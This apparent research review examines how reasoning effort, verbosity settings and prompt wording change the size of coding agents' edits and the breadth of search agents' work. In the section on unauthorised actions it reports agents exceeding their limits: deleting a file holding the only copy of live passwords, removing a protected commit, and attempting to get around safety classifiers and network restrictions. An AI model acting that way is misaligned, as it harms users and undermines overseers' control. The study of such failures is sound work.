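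The popular claim that more reasoning makes excess edits worse holds for only a few models. GPT-5.4, the model in the sixty-line example, fits it best. With reasoning on, its excess distance rose by a fifth and its pass rate fell from 77.0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 shows the same pattern. But GPT-5.5's edits stayed the same size, and those of Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B shrank by a quarter or more.

Each of these averages covers only the tasks that the model solved in that mode, so the averages for the two modes may cover different tasks. For some of the models, Zhu and colleagues also compared only the tasks solved both with and without reasoning. On those tasks, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models, with Claude Opus 4.7 a narrow exception.

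The choice of model matters much more than reasoning. With reasoning off, the averages range from 0.070 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.397 for GPT-5, a gap almost four times the biggest change from reasoning. A larger model isn't necessarily better, though. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the average rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Added complexity and excess distance don't always change together. Reasoning made Qwen 3.6 Plus's edits larger but cut the complexity they added from 0.61 to 0.05. GPT-5.5's edits stayed the same size while their added complexity rose from 0.79 to 1.02.

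Three of the four Claude models made smaller edits with reasoning on, and the fourth barely changed. These results show no sign of the unrequested tidying that Anthropic warns about in Claude Fable 5 at higher effort. However, Fable 5 wasn't among the models tested, and a ten-line function has little surrounding code to tidy. The models also had no other files to open, so the experiment didn't test whether agents change more when they read more, as they often do at higher effort.

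*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives the popular claim some support. It planted one to four bugs in each program and asked models to make minimal edits. Its precision score is roughly the share of edited lines that the fixes needed. With thinking on, DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell from 48.4% to 45.0%, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 71.4% to 79.0%. The thinking version of Kimi K2 also had lower precision than the standard version (51.7% against 56.6%) and passed more tests (74.0% against 64.8%). However, the thinking versions had four times the output limit, and two models are too few to outweigh the mixed results from nineteen.

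More attempts didn't make the models' edits more precise either. On 500 of these programs, models could revise their work up to three times, with or without test results. They solved more tasks, but their precision mostly stayed level or fell. Claude Code, which could run the tests, reached only about 50% precision.

### Asking the model to preserve existing code

Zhu and colleagues' preservation instruction adds "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. Across 50 model settings, it reduced the average excess distance by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the average fell in every setting. It limited edits far more than turning reasoning on or off did. Added complexity also fell, by 26.6%, and the share of tasks solved on the first attempt (Pass@1) rose by 2.3 percentage points.

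Across the 19 models in the table, the instruction lowered the average excess distance somewhat more with reasoning on (from 0.183 to 0.111) than with it off (from 0.184 to 0.125). But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 account for most of that difference, and for 10 of the 19 models the drop was larger with reasoning off.

The instruction changed GPT-5.4's results the most. Without it, reasoning made the model's edits larger and lowered its pass rate, but with it, reasoning made the edits smaller (0.226 against 0.285) and raised the pass rate. The model may use the extra reasoning to pursue whatever goal the prompt suggests, whether that is a sturdier function or a faithful repair.

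Stricter wording reduced excess edits further on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. Its excess distance was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the standard instruction, 0.035 when asked for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three lines. Even with the three-line limit, it solved slightly more tasks than with the plain request.

Results from the plain request may overstate how much models add by default. The request is to "fix and complete" the function, and a model could reasonably take "complete" to include adding missing checks. A user who asked only for a fix might get a smaller edit.

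Zhu and colleagues' use of artificial bugs also affects their results. In a pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, frontier models achieved at least 90% precision on simple operator changes, which resemble many of those bugs. The benchmark therefore uses language models to write more realistic errors. No model in the main test exceeded 72% precision on these errors, even though the prompt asked for minimal edits. Without that request, precision fell for every model the researchers compared, by 40 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

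An instruction to make minimal changes may not work on a whole codebase even if it works on a single function. *Refine After Generation* (2026) found that repair systems given this instruction on whole codebases produced patches as large as those from systems without it.

### Training for small edits

An instruction has to be repeated in every prompt, whereas training can make small edits a habit. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model without a reasoning mode, on 4,141 broken programs and compared four methods:

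- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the known smallest fixes.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning used the model's own passing repairs, keeping those closest to the known fix.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to favour its smallest passing repair over its largest.
- Reinforcement learning scored each attempt for passing the tests and for staying small.

During the reinforcement learning, a failed repair scored −0.2 and a passing repair scored 0.1 minus its excess distance, so a passing repair with an excess distance above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. GPT-5.4's average passing repair at high effort would have scored lower than a failed repair under this rule.

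The table shows results on bug types the models had not seen in training. LiveCodeBench is a general coding benchmark, included to check whether the training damaged other skills.

| Method | Tasks solved | Excess distance | LiveCodeBench change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
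| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the smallest edits on average, but that average covers only the minority of tasks the model still solved. The model solved 93.2% of tasks with the types of bug it had trained on, so it had mostly learned to reverse familiar changes. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved about as many new tasks as the DPO model, with roughly half the excess distance and no loss of general coding skill.

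When the researchers rewarded only correct repairs, the average excess distance was 0.189, almost four times as large as when they also rewarded small edits. This fits the earlier point that training discourages unneeded changes only if the reward penalises them.

The trained model also made smaller excess edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language absent from its repair training. On bugs confined to a single method, its excess distance fell from 0.114 to 0.060, but it solved only 7.0% of them, compared with 7.4% before training. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) used a different reward for small edits and also made single-function repairs more precise without reducing correctness.

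### When a larger change is welcome

A maintainer may want more than the smallest fix. In *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, a Hacker News discussion of the blog post, one commenter recalled the common advice to "refactor as you go", or tidy code whenever you work on it. The commenter said people seldom followed this advice, and its drawbacks became clear once language models began following it. A team that does follow it might welcome `return sum(x)`, the repair with the largest excess distance in the example above.

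A small edit can also be harder to review than a larger one. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* points out that a long, explicit implementation may be easier to understand than a short, complex one, and suggests measuring review time, requested revisions and later defects. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study compared repairs to short functions, where this problem is less likely to arise.

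In the same Hacker News discussion, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he hadn't seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while. This is one user's impression, but a model that rewrites a function in the experiment may behave differently in these tools, because they add their own instructions to the prompt, while the experiment sent only a brief request.

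## Edits in whole repositories and open-ended tasks

An agent working in a whole repository, rather than a ten-line function, decides where to make a change as well as how large to make it. The request also matters more, because a 200-line edit could be too small for "improve this algorithm" and far too large for "correct this date".

### An invitation to rewrite

The largest growth in edits comes from *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks for ambitious changes. It gave agents ten research repositories, most containing code that trains a machine-learning model, and asked them to improve the training algorithm. An agent had four hours and one GPU to read the code, change it and test ideas. The researchers then ran the changed code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluation that the agent could not use.

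They tested three GPT-5.6 models in Codex at six effort levels, from none to max. The table shows the medians at the two ends.

| Codex runs | Lowest effort | Highest effort | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial evaluations | 4 | 16 | 4 times |
| Lines edited | 18 | 246 | 14 times |
| Output tokens | 11,000 | 109,000 | 10 times |
| Cost per task | $1.69 | $34.60 | 20 times |

Chi and colleagues point out that changing a single line can alter how a model learns, while reorganising a thousand may not affect training at all. They therefore had a language model sort each submission's changes into two groups. Some affect only how the run goes, such as how long it trains or which saved version it keeps. Others affect how the model learns, such as the error measure that training tries to reduce.

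The share of submissions that changed how the model learns was 8% with reasoning off ("none"), 39% at low effort, 33% at medium, 49% at high, 65% at xhigh and 64% at max. The 8% is the least reliable figure because only Codex offers "none". It covers at most 30 submissions from the three GPT models, and probably only two submissions made such a change. The other levels also include Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code. The rise from 39% at low to 64% at max is a fairer measure of the effect of effort because it compares the same five models.

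These larger edits were within the request because the task was to improve the algorithm. An agent that only extended the training run had done less than the user asked. Low effort also produced more failures. Of the 19 attempts that scored zero, 12 were at the two lowest effort levels, while the two highest had one each.

On a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm's score and 1 is the best possible result, submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole gap.

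Opus 5's average score was highest at medium effort (0.288) and lower at xhigh (0.190) and max (0.225). The drop comes from a single task, on which the model scored a perfect 1 at the three lower levels and less than 0.17 at the top two. Without that task, Opus 5 does best at max, so the lower averages don't show a general penalty for doing too much.

Even when a task is open-ended, people can disagree about which changes are in scope. One repository performs one-shot pruning, which removes some of a model's weights in a single pass without retraining it. An agent added two rounds of training after the pruning and cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 53.4 to just over 13. This counted as an improvement on the benchmark, but a user who had chosen one-shot pruning to avoid retraining might have objected. Chi and colleagues don't report the agent's effort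 level.

### A detailed specification

An agent has less freedom when the request lists every feature. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build a web application 90 times from one specification. The application was a shared board where team members post cards and move them between columns. A human evaluator checked 14 criteria. When something failed, the evaluator described the error to the agent without suggesting a fix.

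The comparison uses Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code at high and xhigh effort. At each effort level, Mehta ran the model six times under each of four conditions: with the specification alone, with a tool for testing the application in a browser, with a long prompt asking for a polished design, and with a short prompt asking for the same. A run was "first-try perfect" if it met all 14 criteria without a correction. The figures for lines added are medians of the session totals.

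| Condition | First-try perfect, high | First-try perfect, xhigh | Lines added, high | Lines added, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification alone | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2,200 | 2,150 |
| With browser tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1,804 | 2,458 |
| With long design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3,011 | 3,878 |
| With short design prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3,268 | 3,620 |

Mehta's main comparison leaves out the short design prompt, which was added later. Across the other three conditions, runs that were perfect on the first try rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18, and corrections fell from 16 to 3.

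Given only the specification, the agent wrote about as much at high effort as at xhigh. Its median output was 46,000 tokens at high and 45,000 at xhigh, and the applications averaged 1,269 and 1,303 lines of source code, respectively. The additional effort seems to have gone into meeting the request, since most of the failures that disappeared at xhigh were in installing the application or packaging it to run on another machine. The interface was not rated as looking any better at xhigh, and every run without a design prompt got 3 out of 5 for appearance.

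Results were less consistent in the other conditions. At xhigh, the agent added 36% more lines with the browser tool and 29% more with the long design prompt. With the short design prompt, it added 11% more lines and was no more reliable. In one run with that prompt, the agent traced two faults, including cards that could not be dragged, to a blur effect it had added for visual depth. Higher effort may improve reliability less when the prompt adds a second goal that complicates the code.

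Mehta did not check for features outside the specification, so the line counts are only indirect evidence about overreach. The study also covers just one application, built from scratch, so the agent had no existing code to refactor.

### When a small fix would do

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, comes closer to testing for unrequested changes in existing code. It grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Its scope checks can restrict which files an agent touches, limit the number of changed lines, or use a language model to judge whether a change stays inside one function.

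Maintainers can make any criterion a "blocker". A change that fails a blocker scores zero even if it passes every test, so an agent that fixes the bug correctly can still score zero because it also refactored the surrounding code.

The limits in FrontierCode vary by task, so a wide edit doesn't always count as overreach. In one task, the agent must write a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the codebase, so updating only one file would be too little.

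Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports scores from Cognition's runs of the model at all five effort levels. The model scored highest at medium effort, with 53.4 on the main set of 100 tasks, and its score declined at levels above high. Anthropic attributes the decline to a tendency at those levels "to make more changes than the task requires", such as refactoring.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* includes an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers. At low effort, Opus 5 solved a task by changing one character. At xhigh, it made a working fix and refactored 34 lines of surrounding code.

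This is the best evidence so far that higher effort can lead an agent to make changes beyond the request. It matches Anthropic's warning about unrequested tidying in Claude Fable 5, but comes from an independent benchmark. Neither Anthropic nor Lee reports what share of changes failed the scope checks at each effort level, and the overall score can't be used to work this out because it also depends on tests, style and other criteria.

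Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, since excessive tidying reflects less badly on Opus 5 than worse programming would. But it does offer some evidence. When it added a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks, which would be surprising if Opus 5 had simply become worse at finding the right fix. Anthropic also notes that some of the penalised changes may be good ones. That is true, but a maintainer still has to review them.

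The decline is easy to confuse with results from FrontierBench, a separate benchmark of command-line tasks. Higher effort clearly helped there, at least up to xhigh. Anthropic's own runs scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max, and Anthropic treats the difference between xhigh and max as noise. The Decoder nevertheless uses Lee's explanation to account for a lower FrontierBench score at max effort.

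### Fixing a bug in the wrong file

Latitude, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, tried to reproduce the problem. It published a prediction that Claude Opus 5 would do worse at the highest effort level, then ran the model at all five levels and found the opposite.

In one part of the experiment, the agent fixed a single bug without being able to run tests. The program had an event bus, shared code that notifies other functions when something happens. A wrapper called `once()` was supposed to let a function run only once, but the function ran twice if it triggered the same event again. The correct fix was a five-line guard in the wrapper's own file, `once.js`.

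The agent made 13 attempts at each effort level. It fixed the bug in none of them at low or medium, 1 at high, 3 at xhigh and 8 at max. Latitude read the trajectories and found that in the failing runs the agent had diagnosed the bug correctly, but then rewrote `bus.js`, the shared event code, and changed a function's return value that the hidden tests checked.

Latitude describes these rewrites as typical of the failing runs but doesn't count them by effort level. There were 13 failing runs at low effort, 13 at medium, 12 at high, 10 at xhigh and 5 at max. If every failing run made the rewrite, it became much less common as effort increased. Successful runs at max reread `once.js`, added the guard and left the event bus alone.

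This result and the FrontierCode example involve different mistakes. In Lee's example, the agent found the fix and then kept editing. In Latitude's experiment, the rewrite was the agent's attempt at a fix, made in the wrong place. More reasoning could help an agent find the right place for a change and also make it more likely to tidy up afterwards. Higher effort would then tend to shrink edits for bugs that are hard to locate and enlarge them for easy ones.

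The prompts may matter just as much. Latitude told the agent to "change as little as possible" and warned that unrelated edits might fail the hidden tests. It suspects that higher effort mainly makes the model pay more attention to instructions, which helps when the prompt limits the scope and hurts when it doesn't, but it had not tested this when it published. The idea fits GPT-5.4's results on single functions, where reasoning led to larger edits after a plain request and smaller ones after a request to preserve the code.

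In the other part of the experiment, the agent could run the tests. It solved six bugs in all three attempts at every effort level, though max effort cost 1.9 times as much as low. An agent that can run tests can discover that its rewrite has broken something and try again. Latitude does not report how large these fixes were, so they may have contained unnecessary lines.

Latitude's findings from runs where agents had no tests rest on one bug, chosen because it was the only one in the company's collection that had ever produced different results between models. Latitude also sells monitoring, so its advice to give agents a way to check their work suits its business. Still, it released its tasks and raw results, and the data contradicted its prediction. Latitude is less reliable on FrontierCode, where it dismisses the decline as noise by citing scores of 44.4% and 43.3%, which match the published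 results for FrontierBench.

### Do instructions work on a whole repository?

Anthropic's experience with FrontierCode suggests that a short instruction can keep an agent within scope, but *Refine After Generation* seems to show that it can't. The study covers 28 repair systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of November 2025. Their successful changes were all larger than the developers', and the median system changed about 2.2 times as many lines, close to the 2.33 times Goel and colleagues found.

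The researchers grouped the systems by whether their prompts included an explicit instruction to keep changes minimal, only an implicit one, or none. On average, patches were 209% larger than the developers' with an explicit instruction, 191% larger with none, and 50% larger with an implicit one.

These comparisons don't really conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that an instruction reduces excess edits, because the systems compared also use different models, find relevant code in different ways and revise their work to different degrees. A team might also add a strict instruction because its system was already making changes that were too large, and the patches could still be big even if the instruction helped. Zhu and colleagues gave the same model the same broken function with and without an instruction, so their result is much better evidence of what an instruction does.

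*Refine After Generation* also shows that prompts can shrink changes to whole repositories, but can break working solutions in the process. The researchers asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to make finished patches from four systems more concise. The patches became much smaller, but each system lost between 29 and 44 of the tasks it had solved. A model has to know which parts of a change are unnecessary, and that is harder when the code that depends on them is in other files.

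A smaller model trained to trim patches did better, cutting the average excess from 242% to 4%. In almost every setting, the trimming did not reduce the number of solved tasks. Most of the extra lines in those patches were therefore not needed to pass the tests, though some may have been tests or documentation that a maintainer would want.

The study doesn't vary effort, but it found that systems that repeatedly revised their patches exceeded the developers' changes by 406%, compared with 96% for systems that did not. If an agent uses higher effort for more rounds of revision, its patches could grow in the same way. However, the comparison is between different systems, so it shows only that repeated revision and larger patches are correlated.

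In the comparison of how much code a system sees, patches were 73% larger than the developers' when systems selected code by its structure, 221% larger when they used the full repository, and 300% larger when they looked through a fixed window, such as a set number of lines around a suspected bug. Patch size didn't simply grow with the amount of code seen, so choosing the right code to read may matter more than reading less of it. An agent that opens more files at higher effort won't necessarily make a larger change.

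### Actions nobody authorised

Unrequested refactoring mostly takes up a reviewer's time. Agents can also delete files or open private ones, and even a careful review of the final code may come too late to undo the harm. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it changes something or reads from a sensitive location. Their definition applies when the request looks harmless and the agent could complete it without overstepping.

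In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are clearly rubbish, and one is an old file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The run would have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

The researchers compared different models, harnesses and prompts across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when that passage was removed. The rate of overeager actions also depended on the harness, ranging from 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, and from 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

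No AI company appears to have published the rate of such actions at different effort levels. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Opus 5 caught attempts in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, in a few cases, to access a service illegitimately, all to finish the user's task. The figure covers all monitored use, so it doesn't show whether a higher effort setting makes such attempts more common.

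Higher effort could make unauthorised actions either more or less common. Hallie says that Claude goes further between check-ins at higher effort, and the low rates in OpenHands suggest that pausing to ask prevents many unauthorised actions. But an agent that thinks for longer might notice that a file contains passwords. GLM-5.2 removed a protected commit at max effort, but one case isn't enough to establish the direction of the effect.

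Anthropic found that Opus 5 misjudged the scope of some biology tasks and over-engineered its work. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the testers may have contributed to this by setting the effort level too high. He cites no runs at a lower setting, so this is only a guess.

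## Verbosity settings and instructions to be brief

Asking an agent to write less could shorten only its messages, or it could also make its edits smaller and lead it to take fewer actions. A developer who only wants shorter summaries needs to know which of these will happen.

### What OpenAI's verbosity parameter changes

OpenAI introduced the verbosity parameter with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the parameter sets the default length of an answer, but explicit instructions override it. A request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every verbosity level, though their length may vary.

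OpenAI says in its GPT-5 prompting guide that the verbosity parameter affects the length of the final answer, not of the thinking. That suggests an agent's tool calls would stay the same. But OpenAI also calls the parameter the default for the whole "rollout" (the complete run) and suggests overriding it for code that the agent writes through tools. The override would be unnecessary if the parameter never affected that code.

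A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API* supports the narrower reading. The user who wrote it believes the model receives a wordiness score for "the final answer", separate from effort. This is weak evidence, especially because the thread began with a complaint that low verbosity had no effect with reasoning off.

The verbosity parameter clearly affects code that is part of the reply. OpenAI asked GPT-5 mini at each level for a Python program that sorts a million random numbers. The model had no tools, so it wrote the program in its answer.

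| Verbosity | Output tokens | Non-blank lines of code | What the program does besides sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 575 | 14 | Times the sort and prints a sample |
| Medium | 943 | 20 | Also fixes the random seed and checks the order |
| High | 2,381 | 76 | Also takes command-line options and offers a second sorting method |

The request mentioned neither command-line options nor a second method, so a setting for the level of detail can also expand what the code does. In an existing codebase, a reviewer could reasonably call both additions overreach. However, the evidence is one answer per level from a small model writing a new program, and it doesn't show what happens when an agent fixes a bug in an existing file.

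### Brief messages and fuller code at Cursor

According to OpenAI's prompting guide, Cursor tested GPT-5 before its release and found the model's status updates and summaries too long. But it found the code in the model's tool calls too terse, with many single-letter variable names.

Cursor set the verbosity parameter to low and added a prompt instruction asking for clear names, comments where needed and straightforward control flow. The instruction ended with "Use high verbosity for writing code and code tools." According to OpenAI, the combination produced concise updates and much more readable code changes.

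OpenAI gives no line counts. Clearer names and less dense expressions make an edit longer without widening its scope. Cursor also told the model that its edits could be "quite proactive" because users could reject them, which might well lead to wider edits. The case shows that developers can control the verbosity of messages and code separately, but it does not show what low verbosity alone does to edits.

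Cursor also softened a prompt instruction, written for earlier models, that told the agent to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. On small tasks, this instruction had often made GPT-5 search repeatedly when it already had enough information. After the change, the agent made fewer unnecessary tool calls.

Newer models can still write code that is too terse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests telling the model not to treat fewer lines, shorter variable names or dense one-liners as substitutes for simplicity.

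### When a short answer leaves something out

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* comes closest to linking shorter output to less work. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.1 can be too concise to answer completely, and that it may end long agentic tasks before fully solving them. But OpenAI presents these as separate problems and attributes neither to the verbosity parameter.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to treat the length of the final answer as separate from the quality of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that general instructions such as "Be concise" can make responses too brief. It recommends listing what a short answer must keep, such as the supporting evidence, important caveats and the next action.

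A brief reply can also leave out checks that the agent ran. For example, one of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-5.1 instructs a coding agent not to mention builds or tests unless the user asks about them or they block the change.

Instructions to be brief may matter more when reasoning is turned off, because the model then has to do any written planning in its visible output. OpenAI found that prompting GPT-5.1 to think carefully about its tool calls can improve accuracy in this mode, and its sample prompt tells the model to plan extensively before each call. An instruction to write as little as possible would discourage this planning.

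### Effort and reply length in Claude

Anthropic's documentation seems to contradict itself on whether effort changes how much Claude writes. Anthropic's general description says effort affects all output tokens, including text, and lower effort tends to produce terse confirmation messages. But Anthropic also says lowering effort on Claude Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten replies, and effort barely changes their length on Claude Fable 5.2.

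Both statements can be true if most of the change falls on thinking and tool calls, as in this invented example:

| Output tokens | Low effort | xhigh effort | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 times |
| Tool calls | 1,500 | 4,500 | 3 times |
| Final reply | 400 | 440 | 10% |
| Total | 3,900 | 16,940 | 4.3 times |

Every kind of output grows, but the reply accounts for only 40 of the 13,040 additional tokens. A user reading the replies would hardly notice the difference, although the bill would be much higher.

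In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) report measurements that fit this explanation. They ran Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Raising effort from low to xhigh added 12,000 to 16,000 thinking tokens and 23 to 30 turns. They don't report the length of the final replies, so the explanation remains an inference.

An agent that makes more tool calls has more occasions to post progress notes, so it may write more text overall even if its final reply stays the same length.

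For Opus 5, Anthropic offers separate instructions for reply length, progress updates, the length of documents the model writes to disk, and task scope. The reply-length instruction doesn't cover tool calls or edits, so someone who asks only for shorter replies may still get a long report file or changes they didn't request.

### Wording that changes the work

The main experiment in *Prompt-Induced Waste* tests whether wording alone can change what an agent does. It shows which kinds of instruction affect reasoning, tool calls and edits, but it doesn't test verbosity, because none of its 18 prompt versions includes a request for shorter replies.

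Weinberger and Hozez used 24 small coding tasks, such as fixing a function that returned the amount of a discount instead of the discounted price. The baseline prompt named the file to change, the acceptance criteria and the test command, and told the agent to stop when the tests passed. Most other versions added a sentence or two. They set their hypotheses and measures in advance, and scored each run with both hidden and visible tests.

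The experiment included six downloadable models and Claude Sonnet 5 in two harnesses, Claude Code and the much smaller Pi, with 4,644 valid runs in total. The table compares added wordings with the baseline for the downloadable models. Ranges show differences between models, and the changes in tool calls are medians.

| Added wording | Reasoning tokens | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Compare several approaches, then choose one | 2.4 to 7.4 times | +1.5, could be chance |
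| Think very deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times | +1.0, could be chance |
| Be certain and verify repeatedly | 1.3 to 1.9 times | +1.75 after the tests had passed |
| Work efficiently and stop when done | 0.5 to 1.2 times | No detectable change |

The extra work did not clearly improve correctness. Agents solved 95.2% of tasks when asked to compare approaches and 96.5% with the baseline prompt. Repeating the requirements in different words left reasoning almost unchanged, so a longer prompt doesn't by itself make agents do more work.

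Asking for several approaches made the agents reason much more but didn't change the median number of code edits for any of the six models. They typically considered three or four more approaches, discarded about three of them in their reasoning and implemented one. An agent can therefore write several times as much text while doing almost the same work on the files. This may not hold in a large repository, where comparing approaches could require reading more code.

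Asking for certainty had a clearer effect on what agents did, including about one extra test run. In the most extreme case, Kimi K2.6 reran a passing test suite six times. This wording had an especially strong effect on Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, quadrupling its output tokens.

Across all wordings, runs without redundant checks had a median of 6 tool calls, while runs with three or more redundant checks had a median of 15 and cost 18 times as much. The redundant checks may not explain the whole cost difference, because Claude Code ran more tests than Pi and cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task. If the second group had a larger share of Claude Code runs, that would also raise its cost.

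Agents edited files outside the permitted set in 5% to 8% of runs when the prompt invited them to clean up nearby code or told them to ask no questions and do whatever was necessary. They almost never did so with most other wordings. In a follow-up study, Sonnet 5 stayed within the permitted files in all 162 of its runs, even when invited to clean up. But the check covers only file paths, so Run C would pass because its extra changes were all in the right file.

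The instruction to work efficiently is the closest to a brevity instruction, although it limits the work rather than the reply. Agents were to open more files only when the evidence required it and to make the smallest sufficient change. On well-specified tasks, this instruction didn't reduce diagnosis or testing. But on one task with an ambiguous specification, Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because it hadn't opened a requirements file in the repository. With the baseline prompt, it passed in all five runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but they show how an instruction to do less can cause an agent to miss a file it needs.

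Lower effort sometimes left similar gaps on the 25 harder tasks. Sonnet 5 solved 12 at low effort, 19 at high and 17 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved six tasks that it had failed at low effort, and three of those successes held up when the researchers repeated the runs. In all three, the low-effort agent had left the change incomplete across several modules. Opus 5 solved 17, 18 and 16 at the same levels. One of its xhigh failures came from an edit that went beyond the intended scope and broke passing tests.

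### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary verbosity alone and count tool calls, files read or lines changed. A brevity instruction reportedly added to Claude Code's prompt provides some indirect evidence. *Refine After Generation* examines instructions to keep a patch small, but these restrict the code change rather than the text around it.

The test would be easy to run in Codex, where verbosity is a one-line setting, documented in the code change *feat(gpt5): add model_verbosity for GPT‑5 via Responses API (#2108)*. A researcher could run the same tasks at low, medium and high verbosity, holding the model, effort level and prompt fixed. A separate comparison could keep verbosity at medium and add an instruction to keep replies short, since the instruction might affect the agent differently from the setting.

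The tasks should include bugs with a known smallest fix, to reveal unrequested changes, and changes that require updating several files, to reveal omissions. Counting tokens separately for thinking, messages and tool calls would show where any savings came from. The results could then distinguish between three possibilities:

| What low verbosity affects | Messages | Code in edits | Tool calls and files read |
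|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | Shorter | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Everything the agent writes | Shorter | Terser | Same actions, with shorter commands |
| The amount of work | Shorter | Fewer changes | Fewer |

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) shows why total output isn't enough to measure how widely agents read. It compares agents on matched repositories with cleaner and messier code. With cleaner code, agents generated 8.5% fewer output tokens and solved about as many tasks, but read 3.2% more files. The increase in files was small and inconsistent across repositories, but the results give no sign that agents read less widely when they write less.

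Detecting small effects would require many runs. Weinberger and Hozez found that costs typically varied by 12% to 23% around the average when the same task was repeated. If the number of tool calls varied by 20%, a study would need about 63 runs at each verbosity level to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference.

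## Search and browsing agents

A search agent answers questions by running searches and opening the pages they return. It may never edit anything, so the main question is whether effort changes how many searches it runs, how many pages it opens and when it stops.

### Why breadth is different on the web

An agent could in principle read every file in a software repository, but the web has no fixed number of pages. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of 800 questions about recent facts, the evidence for each question comes from an average of 4.2 websites. People with a browser and two hours per question gave up on 78% of the questions they tried.

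A search agent also seldom has a test to run, whereas a failing test may show that a coding agent stopped too soon. A search agent that stops at the first plausible page can give an answer that looks as complete as one drawn from ten. Martin (2026) warns in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, an article for Anthropic, that Claude may answer from the first search result instead of the third when effort is too low. The answer then "looks finished" but rests on partial information.

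There is also no agreed point at which an agent has searched enough. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as running extra searches that add too few correct answers to justify them, so an agent can over-search even while its accuracy improves. The right stopping point also depends on the use, since an agent can stop early in a casual chat but needs exhaustive coverage for legal research.

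High effort doesn't guarantee that an agent searches far enough. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on sites that steer buyers towards particular products. On its hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort failed 50 times. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best available. A buyer would have no reason to suspect that the agent had missed a better one.

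### How many searches an agent runs

Reasoning effort can greatly change how many searches an agent runs. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, on 830 questions at three effort levels. The agent searched a fixed collection of documents with the same search engine each time. "Evidence found" in the table is the share of supporting documents that the agent's searches returned.

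| Effort | Searches per question | Evidence found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.05 | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| Medium | 13.24 | 42.9% | 32.9% |
| High | 26.31 | 52.5% | 36.0% |

The agent ran almost thirteen times as many searches at high effort as at low effort, but found only about three times as much evidence. Going from low to medium effort added 11 searches per question and raised accuracy by 17.7 percentage points. Going from medium to high added another 13 searches but raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The agent was also less overconfident at high effort, which is useful when it has no test to check its answer.

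Better queries can improve accuracy as much as more searching. When the researchers added the agent's current reasoning to each query at medium effort, accuracy rose to 36.1% with an average of 12.96 searches, matching the high-effort result with half as many searches.

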